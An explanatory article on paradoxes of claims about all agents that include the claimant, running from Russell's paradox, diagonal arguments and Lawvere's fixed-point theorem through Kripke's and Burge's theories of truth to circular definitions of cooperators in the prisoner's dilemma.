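# Claims about all agents that include the agent making them: the paradoxes and the restrictions that avoid them

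## What does it mean for a claim about all agents to include the agent who makes it?

In logic, game theory and decision theory, an agent is anything that acts or gives answers, such as a person, a firm or a computer program. Agents often make claims about all agents of some kind. An economist asserts that every trader wants to make money, a forecaster tries to predict what every forecaster will predict, and a moral philosopher proposes a rule for judging everybody. If the economist also trades, or the philosopher counts as part of everybody, the claim includes the agent who makes it. This is usually harmless, but some of these claims fail to settle anything, and some contradict themselves. Logicians encountered the contradictory kind in set theory around 1900, and the tools they built then apply to agents with little change.

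### What "all" covers

The *domain* of a claim with "all" or "every" is the collection of things the claim ranges over. When a host announces that everyone has arrived, for example, the domain is the guests. Someone who asserts that every agent in a domain has some property is committed to a smaller claim about each member: Ana has it, Ben has it, and so on. Anyone who accepts the general claim may therefore put in any member's name and conclude that this member has the property. Logicians call this step instantiation. The paradoxes of self-inclusion all depend on putting in the name of the agent who made the claim or whom it describes.

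A claim about all agents of a kind is a *self-including claim* if its domain contains the agent who makes it, evaluates it, or is defined by it. When the Cretan Epimenides called all Cretans liars, he was in the domain as the speaker, because he was a Cretan himself. An auditor who has to rate the reliability of every auditor in her firm is in the domain as an evaluator. She has to rate herself, and that rating is part of the work she is assessing. An agent can also be in the domain through a definition. If a firm wants "the clerk who files the papers of every clerk", whoever fits that description must also file her own papers.

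Suppose Ana, in a room with nine other people, says that everyone in the room is under seven feet tall. Her claim includes her, so it implies that she is under seven feet tall. Measuring her would settle that, and the result would be the same if she had said nothing. In *Russell's mathematical logic*, the logician Kurt Gödel (1944) gives a linguistic example: "Every sentence (of a given language) contains at least one relation word." This sentence is one of the sentences it refers to, and one can check it against itself by looking for a relation word, such as "contains." In both examples, whether the claim holds for the speaker or the sentence itself does not depend on whether the general claim is true.

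### An agent who cannot exist

Suppose an agent H helps all and only those agents who do not help themselves. Since H is an agent, it is in the domain, and the condition applies to it too. H therefore helps itself exactly when it does not help itself. This is a contradiction, so no such agent exists.

The same argument works for any relation, not just helping. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Russell's Paradox* gives the general form as a theorem of pure logic: for any relation, nothing stands in it to all and only the things that do not stand in it to themselves. The best-known version concerns a village barber who shaves all and only the villagers who do not shave themselves. If we replace shaving with containing, the barber becomes the set of all sets that are not members of themselves. This set is a member of itself exactly when it is not. Bertrand Russell found this contradiction,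 known as *Russell's paradox*, in 1901.

The same proof shows that neither the barber nor Russell's set can exist, but only the set caused serious trouble. An impossible agent becomes a paradox when some theory implies that the agent exists. Early set theorists assumed that any well-defined condition determines a set, so Russell's set had to exist. The same assumption followed from a basic law in Gottlob Frege's foundations for arithmetic, and Russell's letter about the problem reached Frege in June 1902, when the second volume of that work was in press. No theory implied that the barber existed. Yanofsky observes in *A Universal Approach to Self-Referential Paradoxes, Incompleteness and Fixed Points* that people mind much less being told that a village does not exist than that a collection does not form a set.

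### The diagonal argument

A table for three agents makes it easier to see why H is impossible and how general the reason is. Each row records whom one agent helps, and the bold entries show whether each agent helps itself.

| | helps Ana | helps Ben | helps Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ana** | **yes** | no | yes |
| **Ben** | yes | **no** | no |
| **Cleo** | no | yes | **yes** |

The answers down the diagonal are yes, no, yes. Reversing each one gives no, yes, no, which is the pattern of someone who helps Ben and nobody else. H would have to behave in exactly this way in this group, since Ben is the only one who does not help himself. None of the three does, because each person's row differs from the pattern in that person's own column.

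This is a *diagonal argument*, which proves that a list is incomplete by building an item that differs from each listed item at that item's own place. With three agents, counting is enough to prove this, because eight patterns are possible and the list has only three rows. But the diagonal argument also identifies a missing pattern, and it works on infinite lists, where simple counting can't compare the totals. Georg Cantor used it to prove that no list, even an infinite one, contains every set of whole numbers.

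Hiring a fourth agent, Dora, to help Ben and neither Ana nor Cleo does not repair the table, because Dora now has a column of her own. Her row has a yes in that column if she helps herself and a no if she does not, and the pattern for the enlarged group requires the opposite in each case. Higuchi (2026) shows in *A Survey on Lawvere's Fixed-Point Theorem* that a larger table never helps, because each new row fails to match the pattern at its own diagonal entry.

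The construction does not need the diagonal. Yanofsky notes that changing at least one entry in every row is enough. In the table above, Ben helps Ana, Cleo helps Ben and Ana helps Cleo. Reversing these three entries gives the pattern "help nobody", which is also missing from the table and was built without using how any agent treats themselves. The circularity returns only if we suppose that a listed agent has the new pattern, because the entry reversed in that agent's row would then have to be its own opposite.

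### Two ingredients of a contradiction

In 1969 F. William Lawvere showed that Cantor's theorem, Russell's paradox and Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, among others, are instances of one argument. He stated it in category theory, an abstract language for structures and the maps between them. Yanofsky restates it with ordinary sets and functions, which are enough for a table of agents.

Let E(a, x) be the answer that agent a gives about agent x. The answers may be yes and no, or numbers, or anything else. Let g be an operation that turns each answer into an answer. A *fixed point* of g is an answer that g leaves unchanged. Now form a new pattern h by applying g along the diagonal, so that h(x) = g(E(x, x)). Suppose some agent a has this pattern as its row. Then E(a, x) = h(x) for every x, and in particular for x = a:

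E(a, a) = h(a) = g(E(a, a)).

So E(a, a) is a fixed point of g. If g has no fixed point, no agent has the pattern h. The same calculation proves that if every pattern belongs to some agent, then every operation on the answers has a fixed point.

A contradiction therefore arises only if every pattern of behaviour belongs to some agent and some operation on the answers has no fixed point. Swapping yes and no has no fixed point, and this operation rules out H. Sending a probability p to 1 − p does have a fixed point, at 1/2. Yanofsky concludes from the general scheme that there are really no paradoxes, only limitations, and that ignoring a limitation leads to an inconsistency.

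The first ingredient is stronger than the proof requires. As Higuchi points out, the calculation for a given operation uses only the row for h. A theory of agents may therefore exclude nearly every conceivable pattern and still be inconsistent, if it implies that some agent has the pattern h.

A restriction can therefore act in three places. First, it can shrink the domain. If H has to help all and only the *other* agents who do not help themselves, the condition no longer applies to H's treatment of itself, so H may help itself or not. Likewise, a helper from the next village can help all and only the villagers who do not help themselves, because the argument proves only that such a helper is not a villager.

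A restriction can also limit what the agents represent, as it does in modern set theory. As Higuchi explains, modern set theory drops the assumption that every condition determines a set, and instead lets one separate out a subset from a set already given. Given a set A, there is a set of those members of A that are not members of themselves. The diagonal argument then proves, without contradiction, that this set is not a member of A.

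Another way to avoid the paradox is to allow answers other than a definite yes or no. Suppose H helps each agent with a probability equal to one minus the probability that the agent helps itself. Applied to H, this condition is p = 1 − p, which H can meet by helping itself half the time. Random answers are important in the theory of agents who predict one another. Giving no answer can also work. No computer program that always halts can reproduce, on request, every yes-or-no program that always halts. Higuchi notes that this does not rule out a list that includes programs that run forever on some inputs, because they give no answer there to reverse.

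Allowing more answers than yes and no helps only when the operations on those answers are also limited. If "undecided" is added, the operation that sends yes to no and sends both no and undecided to yes has no fixed point. Yanofsky uses this operation to rebuild the liar paradox against people who call the liar's sentence meaningless. The operation "answer 1 if p is below 1/2, and 0 otherwise" likewise has no fixed point among the probabilities. Any collection of two or more answers has some operation without a fixed point, and Higuchi proves that with ordinary sets and unrestricted functions, the agents can represent every pattern only when there is just one possible answer. The probabilistic H avoids the problem because 1 − p changes continuously with p. A continuous operation on the numbers from 0 to 1 always has a fixed point. Its output is at least the input at 0 and at most the input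 at 1, so the two must be equal somewhere in that range.

### No solution, one, or several

The idea of a fixed point extends from single answers to whole conditions. We can treat a self-including condition as a procedure that takes a trial assignment of answers and returns the answers the condition then requires. A fixed point of the condition is an assignment that the procedure returns unchanged, which makes it a consistent solution. In the case of H, small changes in wording change the number of solutions.

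| H helps | What follows for H itself | Does H help itself? |
|---|---|---|
| all and only those who do not help themselves | yes exactly if no | no consistent answer |
| all who do not help themselves, and perhaps others | if no, then yes | yes |
| only those who do not help themselves, and perhaps not all of them | if yes, then no | no |
| all and only those who help themselves | yes exactly if yes | either answer |

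The last row contains no contradiction, but it does not determine whether H helps itself, so the answer has to come from something other than the definition.

The same thing happens when the circle runs through two agents. Higuchi works through a pair of equations that one can read as rules for Ana and Ben. Ana helps if she has a reason of her own or if Ben helps. Ben helps if he is able to and Ana helps. When Ana has a reason of her own, the only solution is that she helps and Ben joins her if he is able. When Ana has no such reason and Ben is unable, the only solution is that neither helps. But when Ana has no such reason and Ben is able, there are two solutions. In one, both help, each because the other does, and in the other, neither helps.

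One can choose between solutions by starting from "nobody helps" and applying the rules repeatedly until nothing changes. If Ana has a reason to help and Ben is able to, Ana begins to help at the first step and Ben at the second, and the process stops there. If Ana has no reason to help, nobody ever begins, although mutual help would be just as consistent. With rules of this kind, the process always stops, because one agent's decision to help never gives the other a reason to stop helping, so each round can add helpers but not remove any. If Ana instead copies Ben while Ben does the opposite of Ana, the two rules have no joint solution, and the process never stops.

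### The vicious-circle principle

Russell traced the contradictions to the use of "all" in definitions. He thought a totality was illegitimate if its existence would create new members definable only in terms of the whole. To rule out such totalities, he proposed the *vicious-circle principle*, that nothing may be defined by reference to a totality that would include it. He and Alfred North Whitehead built this principle into *Principia Mathematica*. Logicians call a definition that breaks it *impredicative*. The definition of H is impredicative because it introduces an agent by its relation to all agents, including H. The definition of Russell's set is impredicative too.

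The rule also excludes much besides the paradoxes. Frank Ramsey objected in the 1920s that people can harmlessly identify a man as the tallest in a group, even though this description refers to a totality that includes him. "The tallest person in the room" may fail to single anyone out if two people tie, but it cannot produce a contradiction, because the heights were there before the description. A defender of Russell could answer that the tallest person also has a name, so we could identify that person without referring to everyone in the room. Gödel's example from mathematics is harder to answer this way. The axioms of classical mathematics imply that there are real numbers which its own formalism can define only by reference to all real numbers. Gödel took this as evidence against the rule and in favour of the mathematics.

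He also found that Russell had treated three different rules as one. The rules say that no totality can contain members *definable only in terms of* it, members *involving* it, or members *presupposing* it. Gödel thought the "involving" and "presupposing" versions much more plausible, but only the "definable" version excludes impredicative definitions. He argued against that version by distinguishing between constructing an object and describing it. Nobody can construct an object from a collection that must already contain it. But if the object exists independently, there is nothing absurd in describing it by means of a collection to which it belongs, because the description refers to the whole collection while the object itself need not involve it.

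Ramsey, Gödel and W. V. Quine objected that the vicious-circle principle fits badly with a realistic view of the domain, which Russell himself held. Jung (1999) defends the principle against this objection in *Russell, Presupposition, and the Vicious-Circle Principle*. Yanofsky questions whether self-reference is to blame for the paradoxes if one can generate them without going along the diagonal, but he leaves the question open.

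Both halves of Gödel's distinction apply to agents. The people in a room exist before anyone describes them, so a description can refer to all of them without causing a problem. But a strategy is often still being formed when it is described. Suppose a player decides to do something different from what every strategy in use, including her own, does against itself. Her strategy isn't finished yet, so the definition has to create the very thing it refers to. Gödel accepted Russell's principle for things of this sort.

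## When does a statement about all speakers contradict itself?

Whether a statement is true can depend on whether that same statement is true. The oldest example is the remark by Epimenides, a Cretan, that all Cretans are liars. Liars sometimes tell the truth, so the remark causes a problem only if it means that everything Cretans say is false.

### Epimenides and the other Cretans

On this reading the remark cannot be true. If it were, everything Cretans say would be false, including the remark itself. But it can be false. If a Cretan shepherd once said that it was raining, and it was, then Epimenides is wrong and no contradiction follows.

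Epimenides, a Cretan, said that everything Cretans say is false. This is paradoxical only if every other Cretan statement is false. In that case, if his remark were false too, everything Cretans say would be false, which would make the remark true. But if it were true, it would be false, because it is itself a Cretan statement.

People can make a paradoxical statement without noticing. According to one story, Russell asked the philosopher G. E. Moore whether he always told the truth, and Moore said no. Russell thought this was the only false thing Moore had ever said. Kripke points out in *Outline of a Theory of Truth* (1975) that if everything else Moore said was true, this answer was paradoxical rather than false.

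### Prior's theorem

When the facts are kinder, it seems safe to conclude that Epimenides simply said something false. Alonzo Church saw a difficulty even here in 1946, as Futility Closet's *Cretan Trouble* (2011) recounts, and the logician Arthur Prior turned it into a theorem in 1961. The proof is short:

1. A Cretan says that nothing said by a Cretan is the case.
2. If he were right, then what he said would not be the case either. So he is wrong.
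3. Since he is wrong, something said by a Cretan is the case.
4. That cannot be his own remark, so Cretans have said at least two different things.

The proof does not depend on anything about Crete or even about speech. In another of Prior's versions, if a schizophrenic fears that nothing feared by a schizophrenic is the case, then schizophrenics fear at least two things. The theorem also implies that, unless some Cretan says something else, no Cretan can say that nothing said by a Cretan is the case.

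This is disturbing because whether other Cretans ever spoke is a matter of history. Epimenides cannot, just by speaking, cause a shepherd to have said something true years earlier. The result conflicts with David Hume's principle that no logical necessity connects distinct events.

Prior found the same problem in a puzzle from the medieval logician John Buridan. A and B each say something true, C says something false, and D says that the four of them have said as many truths as falsehoods. If D is right, there are three truths and one falsehood, so D is wrong. If D is wrong, there are two of each, so D is right. It therefore seems to follow from logic alone that these four people cannot all have said these things. Prior reluctantly accepted that circumstances sometimes prevent people from saying or thinking something. He also saw no reason to conclude that D, rather than A, B or C, had failed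 to say anything.

Mackie, in *What Can We Learn from the Paradoxes?*, asks what would happen if Epimenides made his remark and no Cretan ever said anything else, a case the proof rules out. Epimenides could still make the remark, but it would have no truth value. Mackie argues that the proof went wrong by assuming that the remark must be either true or not true. Likewise, all four people in Buridan's puzzle speak, and only D's statement lacks a truth value. If B's statement were false instead of true, we could consistently count D's statement as either true or false, so again nothing would settle which it is.

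Mackie explains why Epimenides' remark has no truth value. Epimenides asserts that all other Cretan statements are false and that his own is false too. Spelling out the second part gives "it is false that it is false that...", which never reaches a subject matter that could make the remark true or false. Prior replied that this leaves people who discuss such remarks contradicting themselves, so Mackie still has to explain how they can consistently describe a remark that has no truth value.

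Tucker's *Propositions and Paradoxes* compares three strategies. Prior's limits which attitudes people can have, and Mackie's allows for cases that are neither true nor false. The third limits what "all" ranges over when it applies to propositions.

### Dean and Nixon

Kripke's best-known example comes from the Watergate scandal. John Dean, formerly President Richard Nixon's White House lawyer, says, "All of Nixon's utterances about Watergate are false." Nixon says, "Everything Dean says about Watergate is false." Both statements are about Watergate, so each applies to the other. Whether they are true depends on what else the two men have said about Watergate.

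| Has Dean said anything else that is true? | Has Nixon? | Dean's general statement | Nixon's general statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | true | false |
| yes | yes | false | false |
| no | yes | false | true |
| no | no | true exactly if Nixon's is false | true exactly if Dean's is false |

In the first row, Dean's other true statement makes Nixon's general statement false. Everything else Nixon has said about Watergate is also false, so Dean's general statement is true. The last row also produces no contradiction, but it has two consistent solutions. Either man could be right and the other wrong, and the facts don't determine which.

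A contradiction arises only if one speaker says that what the other says is true. In another of Kripke's examples, Jones's only assertion about Watergate is that most of Nixon's assertions about it are false. Nixon says that everything Jones says about Watergate is true. Suppose Nixon has made ten other assertions about Watergate.

If five of the ten are false, his statement about Jones determines whether most of Nixon's eleven assertions are false. If Jones is right, that statement is true, so only five of the eleven are false and Jones is wrong. If Jones is wrong, the statement is false, so six of the eleven are false and Jones is right. The contradiction doesn't arise if six of the ten are false, because six is already a majority of the eleven and Jones is right. It also doesn't arise if only four are false, because then at most five of the eleven can be false and Jones is wrong.

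The words are the same in all three cases. Kripke concludes that we cannot identify paradoxical sentences in advance by examining their form or meaning. Jones made an ordinary political accusation, and a good theory has to allow such accusations even though unlucky facts can make them paradoxical.

### Types and levels of language

Russell's own solution removes that risk. His theory of types, which he based on the vicious-circle principle, sorts propositions into orders. First-order propositions do not generalise about propositions, second-order propositions generalise about all first-order ones, and so on. Nobody can speak of all propositions without specifying an order, so Epimenides can say at most something like "every first-order proposition that Cretans assert is false." This is a second-order proposition, so it isn't one of the propositions it is about. If Cretans have never asserted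 a first-order truth, it is simply true.

In the 1930s the logician Alfred Tarski developed a similar hierarchy for the word "true." He began with a language L₀ that cannot describe the truth of its own sentences. A second language, L₁, has a word for "true sentence of L₀", a third, L₂, has a word for "true sentence of L₁", and so on. No sentence can assert its own falsehood, because the word "false" in each language applies only to sentences of the language below. Kripke stresses that Tarski proved, and did not just stipulate, that a language cannot contain its own truth predicate if it can describe its own grammar and each of its predicates is either true or false of every object.

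Both theories impose a *level restriction*, a rule that a claim, theory or agent may refer only to those on lower levels than its own. Under such a rule, Dean and Nixon cannot both make the statements they want to make, because each wants his statement to cover the other's. If Dean speaks at the higher level, only his statement covers the other's, and if they speak at the same level, neither does. A level restriction removes the contradictions, but it also excludes an exchange that people understand and can often judge correctly. Most of the table above, for example, was easy to fill in.

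Kripke adds that speakers usually don't know which level they need. Nixon may have said that his chief of staff told the truth in calling Dean a liar, and the level of that statement depends on what Dean said. If Dean chooses too low a level for "all of Nixon's utterances", his statement leaves some of them out. Kripke thinks a statement like Dean's should be free to "seek its own level", which depends on what Nixon actually said.

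Infinite series also pose a problem. Someone can say that snow is white, then that the first sentence is true, then that the second sentence is true, and so on, using a higher level each time. Saying that all the sentences in the series are true requires a level above every finite level. Kripke found in 1975 that the existing literature did not define such levels, and that defining them was technically difficult.

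### Building truth in stages

Kripke instead keeps a single word "true" and lets it apply to sentences that contain it, but he allows some sentences to have no truth value. He imagines explaining the word to someone who has never heard it. The learner may call a sentence true whenever she may assert it, and false whenever she may deny it. At first she can apply this rule only to sentences without "true" or "false." Once she has judged those, she can judge some sentences about them, and then some sentences about those.

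If some sentences have no truth value, we need rules for combining them with sentences that do. Kripke mainly uses rules from the logician Stephen Kleene. Under these rules, a statement about all members of a group is false if it fails for one member, even if other cases remain undecided. It is true only if it holds for every member.

Suppose Dean has also truly said that there was a break-in, and Nixon has also falsely said that there was none. The learner then judges the statements in this order.

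| Stage | New verdicts | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Dean's statement about the break-in is true, and Nixon's denial is false | the facts about the break-in |
| 1 | Nixon's general statement is false | Dean has said something true |
| 2 | Dean's general statement is true | both of Nixon's statements are false |

Each stage has a set S₁ of sentences that count as true and a set S₂ of sentences that count as false, with no sentence in both. Kripke defines an operation φ that takes such a pair, evaluates the whole language with "true" applying to the members of S₁ and not to those of S₂, and returns the new sets of true and false sentences. The process begins with both sets empty.

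The process works because φ is *monotone*, meaning that adding verdicts to its input never removes or reverses a verdict in its output. The sets can therefore only grow, just as Ana and Ben's rules for helping each other could only add helpers. The language has a limited set of sentences, so the growth must end, though possibly only after infinitely many stages. The process then reaches a fixed point, a pair with φ(S₁, S₂) = (S₁, S₂), at which the language contains its own truth predicate.

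Kripke calls a sentence *grounded* if it has a truth value at this smallest fixed point. Its level is the first stage at which it gets one, so Dean's general statement has level 2 here. If the two men had said different things, it could have had a different level or none. Kripke thus keeps levels, but speakers don't have to choose them beforehand.

If neither man has said anything else that is true, the truth value of each general statement depends on that of the other, so neither is grounded. In some larger fixed points, however, one statement is true and the other false. Kripke calls a sentence *paradoxical* only if it has no truth value at any fixed point. By this definition, Dean's and Nixon's statements are never paradoxical. Jones's accusation is paradoxical when exactly five of Nixon's ten other assertions are false, and so is Epimenides's remark when all other Cretan statements are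 false.

### The strengthened liar

Truth-value gaps let us treat "This sentence is false" as neither true nor false. They work less well for "This sentence is not true", which logicians call the *strengthened liar*. If this sentence has no truth value, it is not true. But anyone who utters it asserts exactly that, so the utterance seems to be true. For Gaifman (1992), in *Pointer to Truth*, the puzzle is that we seem unable to state the correct conclusion without repeating the sentence we are rejecting, or an equivalent one.

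Kripke's language avoids the contradiction because when a sentence is undecided, the statement that it is not true is also undecided. The language cannot also have a stronger "not" that turns both false and undecided into true. That operation has no fixed point, since it leaves none of the three values unchanged. It would also destroy monotonicity, because a negation counted as true while the original sentence was undecided might have to become false later.

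The drawback is that speakers of the language cannot say that the process never makes the liar true, although the theory implies this. Kripke says it in a separate language, a metalanguage, and concedes that the "ghost of the Tarski hierarchy" is still there. He also considers a version in which, once the process has finished, "true" becomes false of every sentence still undecided. Speakers can then say that the liar is not true. But "true" now describes truth in the language as it was before the change, and describing truth in the changed language again requires a metalanguage.

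### Levels that depend on context

The philosopher Tyler Burge took the second thought about the strengthened liar as a guide to how the word "true" works. Leonard's *Burge's Contextual Theory of Truth and the Super-Liar Paradox* illustrates the theory with a man who believes he is in Room 398 and wants to warn people about a fraudulent professor in Room 399. He writes on the board that no sentence on the board in Room 399 is true. But he is actually in Room 399, and his sentence is the only one on the board. On reflection, we conclude that his sentence is not true, and then that it is true after all, since there is no true sentence on that board.

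Burge accepts both conclusions. He treats "true" as an indexical, a word like "here" whose application shifts with the context. The man's sentence is not true in the sense he used when he wrote it, trueᵢ. It is true in a wider sense, trueₖ, that becomes available when we reflect on the sentence. There are levels, as in Tarski's theory, but the context sets them, so the speaker does not have to choose one.

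If the context gives Dean and Nixon the same level i, the first three rows of the table don't change. Burge's theory lets trueᵢ apply to sentences that contain it, unless they are defective in the way the liar sentence is. In the last row both general statements are defective, so neither is trueᵢ. If we take "false" to mean "not true", each man was therefore correct about the other, and an observer who reflects on the exchange can call both statements trueₖ. In Kripke's smallest fixed point, neither statement has a truth value.

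This raises a problem with a further sentence, "This sentence is not true at any level", which Leonard calls a Super-Liar. If it is not true at any level, it seems to be true at the next level up, but if it is true at some level, it is not true there. Burge had already replied that his theory concerns the word "true", not the phrase "true at a level". On his view, the subscripts are labels that show how context works, and nobody can generalise over them. Leonard answers that the man in Room 399 could have written that no sentence on the board there "will ever be true", or that the sentence there is not true no matter how you judge it. These are ordinary English sentences, and Burge set out to explain ordinary English, so he can't easily dismiss them as misuses of his notation.

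### Can anyone state a level restriction?

A defender of levels wants to say that no statement covers statements of all levels. As with Epimenides's remark, we have to ask which statements this claim covers. If it covers statements of every level, she has made the kind of statement she calls impossible. If it covers only statements below some level, she has not ruled out a higher-level statement that covers statements of all levels.

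Frederic Fitch raised this objection to the theory of types in his 1946 article *Self-Reference in Philosophy*, reprinted in Bartlett's *Reflexivity* (1992). Timothy Williamson made a similar argument in 2003 against philosophers who hold that nobody can speak about absolutely everything. By "everything" in their claim, they mean either absolutely everything, in which case they have just spoken about it, or some smaller domain, which people can obviously speak about.

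The usual reply is that the restriction is a *schema*, a pattern whose instances one accepts one at a time. A teacher can tell a class that he will accept "if p, then p" for any sentence they put in place of p. He is then committed to whatever instance a student produces, but he has not made a statement about all sentences. Similarly, a defender of levels can accept, for any particular statement someone puts to her, that it covers only lower levels. In his dissertation, *Analogues of the Liar Paradox in Systems of Epistemic Logic* (1987), Robert Koons drew on remarks by Russell and Charles Parsons to work out the kind of schematic generality such a theory needs.

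The reply avoids the contradiction, but a schema is weaker than a statement. To deny a schema, a person would have to say that some instance of it fails, and "some instance" ranges over all the instances at once. The defender can therefore reject any particular counterexample, but cannot state the general view that a counterexample exists, or say that this view is false.

### From statements to beliefs

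Paradoxes like the liar also arise when we replace truth with belief. Holliday and Pacuit discuss the sentence "Ann does not believe this sentence is true." If Ann believes the sentence is true, it is false, and she can see that it is false if she knows what she believes. If she doesn't believe it, it is true, and she can work that out too by reflecting on her own mind. So Ann cannot be consistent, know what she believes and draw every conclusion that follows, all at once.

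Koons (1992) argues that a paradox of this kind underlies several puzzles in game theory, especially those about reputation. His book *Paradoxes of Belief and Strategic Rationality* discusses the chain-store paradox, named by the economist Reinhard Selten. A chain store faces a series of rivals, each deciding whether to open a competing shop. If a rival enters, the store can start a price war, which would lose it money but may deter later rivals.

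A two-town version is enough to show how belief can become circular. A rational store will not fight in the second town, since there is nobody left to deter, so the second rival will stay out only if she believes that the store is irrational and fights regardless of cost. Suppose that she has just watched it fight in the first town, that scaring her off would be worth more to the store than the fight cost, and that a store which fights irrationally once will do so again. If the fight justifies her in believing that the store is irrational, she will stay out. But then the fight was profitable and a rational store would have fought too, so the fight was not evidence of irrationality. If the fight does not justify this belief, she will enter. Then the fight was a waste of money, and only an irrational store would have fought, so the belief was justified after all.

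The circle comes from assuming that all players, including the one doing the reasoning, are rational and know this about one another, even though neither player has uttered a sentence about itself. Some logicians had hoped to avoid such paradoxes by not allowing sentences about belief to refer to themselves. The chapter *Doxic paradoxes without self-reference* in Koons's book cites results by Nicholas Asher and Hans Kamp, and by Donald Perlis, that this is not enough. *Self-Reference and the Acyclicity of Rational Choice* (Gaifman 1999) also uses the liar paradox as a model for a puzzle about choice.

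One way to avoid the contradiction is to use probabilities, as with the agent H. Suppose the fight costs the store 1 and keeping the second rival out is worth 3. If she stays out with probability 1/3, the store gains 3 × 1/3 = 1 on average, which covers the cost, so fighting leaves it neither better nor worse off. Game theorists call a plan that chooses at random with fixed odds a mixed strategy.

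In another chapter, *Doxic paradoxes and reputation effects in iterated games* (1992), Koons accepts that such strategies can remove the paradox, but argues that they are not satisfactory in general when they require unequal odds, as this one does. One reason for doubt is that the rival will randomise only if she expects to do equally well by entering and by staying out, so she has no self-interested reason to choose one third over, say, one half. Koons shows that the paradox returns if we rule out such strategies.

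His solution adapts the levels of Parsons and Burge to belief. The level of "justified" changes during the rival's reasoning. She can conclude at one level that the fight does not justify her belief. After reflecting on that conclusion, she can conclude at a higher level that it does. The two conclusions no longer contradict each other, but we must now also assign a level to the assumption that all players hold only justified beliefs.

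## Can a class of agents be defined by how its members treat one another?

Some theories of cooperation advise agents to cooperate with others of their own kind, then define that kind as agents who cooperate with one another. To find out whether Ana belongs, we have to check how she treats the members, so we already need to know who they are. This circularity has caused the most trouble in discussions of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does.

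### The Prisoner's Dilemma

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. The table gives their payoffs, with Ana's first.

| | Ben cooperates | Ben defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Ana defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Ana and Ben each get one more point by defecting, whatever the other does. If both therefore defect, they get 1 point each, although they could have had 2 each by both cooperating. Mutual defection is also the game's only *Nash equilibrium*, a combination of choices from which no player can gain by changing only their own. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher first studied such a game at the RAND Corporation in 1950. Albert Tucker later added the story of two prisoners whom a prosecutor tempts to confess.

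### Superrational players and constrained maximizers

In 1983 Douglas Hofstadter argued in *Scientific American* that some players, whom he called *superrational*, should cooperate even in a single round. A superrational player assumes that all superrational players will reach the same conclusion, since they are all reasoning correctly about the same problem. If Ana and Ben are both superrational, they will either both cooperate and get 2, or both defect and get 1. Each prefers 2, so both cooperate.

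A weaker link between the players can also favor cooperation. If Ben makes the same choice as Ana with probability q, she can expect 2q points if she cooperates and q + 3(1 − q) = 3 − 2q if she defects, so she expects more from cooperating when q is above 3/4. Critics reply that Ana's choice doesn't cause Ben's, so she still gets one more point by defecting, whatever he is going to do.

The definition is also circular, because it describes superrational players as those who expect superrational players to choose alike. Ana therefore needs to know what the class is before she can tell whether Ben belongs to it, and she can use Hofstadter's argument only if he does. Choosing alike isn't enough to make them cooperate, because players who always defect also choose alike. Hofstadter gets cooperation by adding that each player picks the best of the outcomes in which everyone makes the same choice.

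In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier proposed a different kind of cooperator, the *constrained maximizer*, who cooperates with people she expects to be similarly disposed and defects against everyone else. He thought people can often recognise one another's dispositions, so a constrained maximizer benefits from cooperation that others would refuse to a known defector. As *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice* (McClennen 2009) describes the view, it can be rational to be disposed to follow a fair cooperative scheme instead of choosing whatever maximises one's own utility.

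To be "similarly disposed" seems to mean being disposed to cooperate with people who are similarly disposed. Smith (1991), in *Deriving Morality from Rationality*, and Danielson (1992), in *Artificial Morality*, objected that a definition like this presupposes the class it is supposed to define. Ana has to know whether Ben would cooperate with someone like her before she can decide, and Ben has to know the same about Ana. In a review of an article on this problem, MacDonald describes Danielson's version as an infinite regress, in which Ana's choice is conditional on Ben's, which is conditional on hers, and so on.

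In reply, Richmond Campbell suggested in 1985 that agents should make their choice depend on some observable feature of the other player. If all the cooperators wore a badge, for example, "cooperate with anyone who wears the badge" would not be circular, because it mentions badges instead of cooperators. But a defector can wear a badge too, so Campbell's reply needs a feature that nobody can have without behaving in the right way. Wärneryd, in *Rationality, Transparency, and Evolutionary Selection*, argues that evolution cannot solve this problem by giving cooperators a physical feature that signals how they will behave.

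### The objection as equations

Let x be 1 if Ana cooperates and 0 if she defects, and let y be the same for Ben. If each of them does whatever the other does, then x = y and y = x. As with the rules for helping, there are two solutions. Either both cooperate or both defect.

As before, there is also no solution if Ana copies Ben and Ben is a *contrarian*, who does the opposite of what the other player does to him. If both players are contrarians, then x = 1 − y and y = 1 − x, which has two solutions. In each, one player cooperates and the other defects. But if the players are copies of the same program, have the same information and don't choose at random, they must make the same move. Then x = y, so x = 1 − x, which has no solution.

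The next table shows how four kinds of agent treat one another. The conditional cooperator does whatever its opponent does. The bold entries show how each agent treats a copy of itself.

| | toward the cooperator | toward the defector | toward the conditional cooperator | toward the contrarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Unconditional cooperator** | **cooperates** | cooperates | cooperates | cooperates |
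| **Unconditional defector** | defects | **defects** | defects | defects |
| **Conditional cooperator** | cooperates | defects | **either** | no consistent move |
| **Contrarian** | defects | cooperates | no consistent move | **no consistent move** |

Suppose a club admits an agent if and only if it cooperates with its own copy. The unconditional cooperator gets in and the unconditional defector does not. The conditional cooperator, which cooperates only if the other agent does, can be admitted or excluded without contradiction. The contrarian, which does the opposite of what the other agent does, can't consistently be admitted or excluded. It also illustrates why Wärneryd calls complete transparency of decision procedures logically inconsistent. If every agent could see what every other agent was going to do and respond in any way, a contrarian could meet its own copy, and each would have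 to do the opposite of the other even though copies act alike.

In practice, two programs that wait for each other's move may run forever. Danielson avoided this by writing approximations that cooperate with their own copies. One approximates Gauthier's constrained maximizer. Another, the *reciprocal cooperator*, cooperates only with players that would cooperate if it cooperated and defect if it defected. The two get the same payoff against each other, but against an unconditional cooperator the reciprocal cooperator defects and gets 3, while the constrained maximizer cooperates and gets 2. So agents that cooperate with one another can still differ in how they treat other agents.

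### Putting the agents in order

The equations are not circular if one player moves first. If Ben sees Ana's move before making his own, "do the same" and "do the opposite" each determine his move.

This doesn't guarantee cooperation. David Hume imagined two farmers whose corn ripens on different days. Each could help the other with the harvest, but the one who gets help first has no selfish reason to return it. The other foresees this and doesn't help, so both lose their harvests. But if the second player has to imitate the first, Ana gets 2 by cooperating and only 1 by defecting, so she cooperates.

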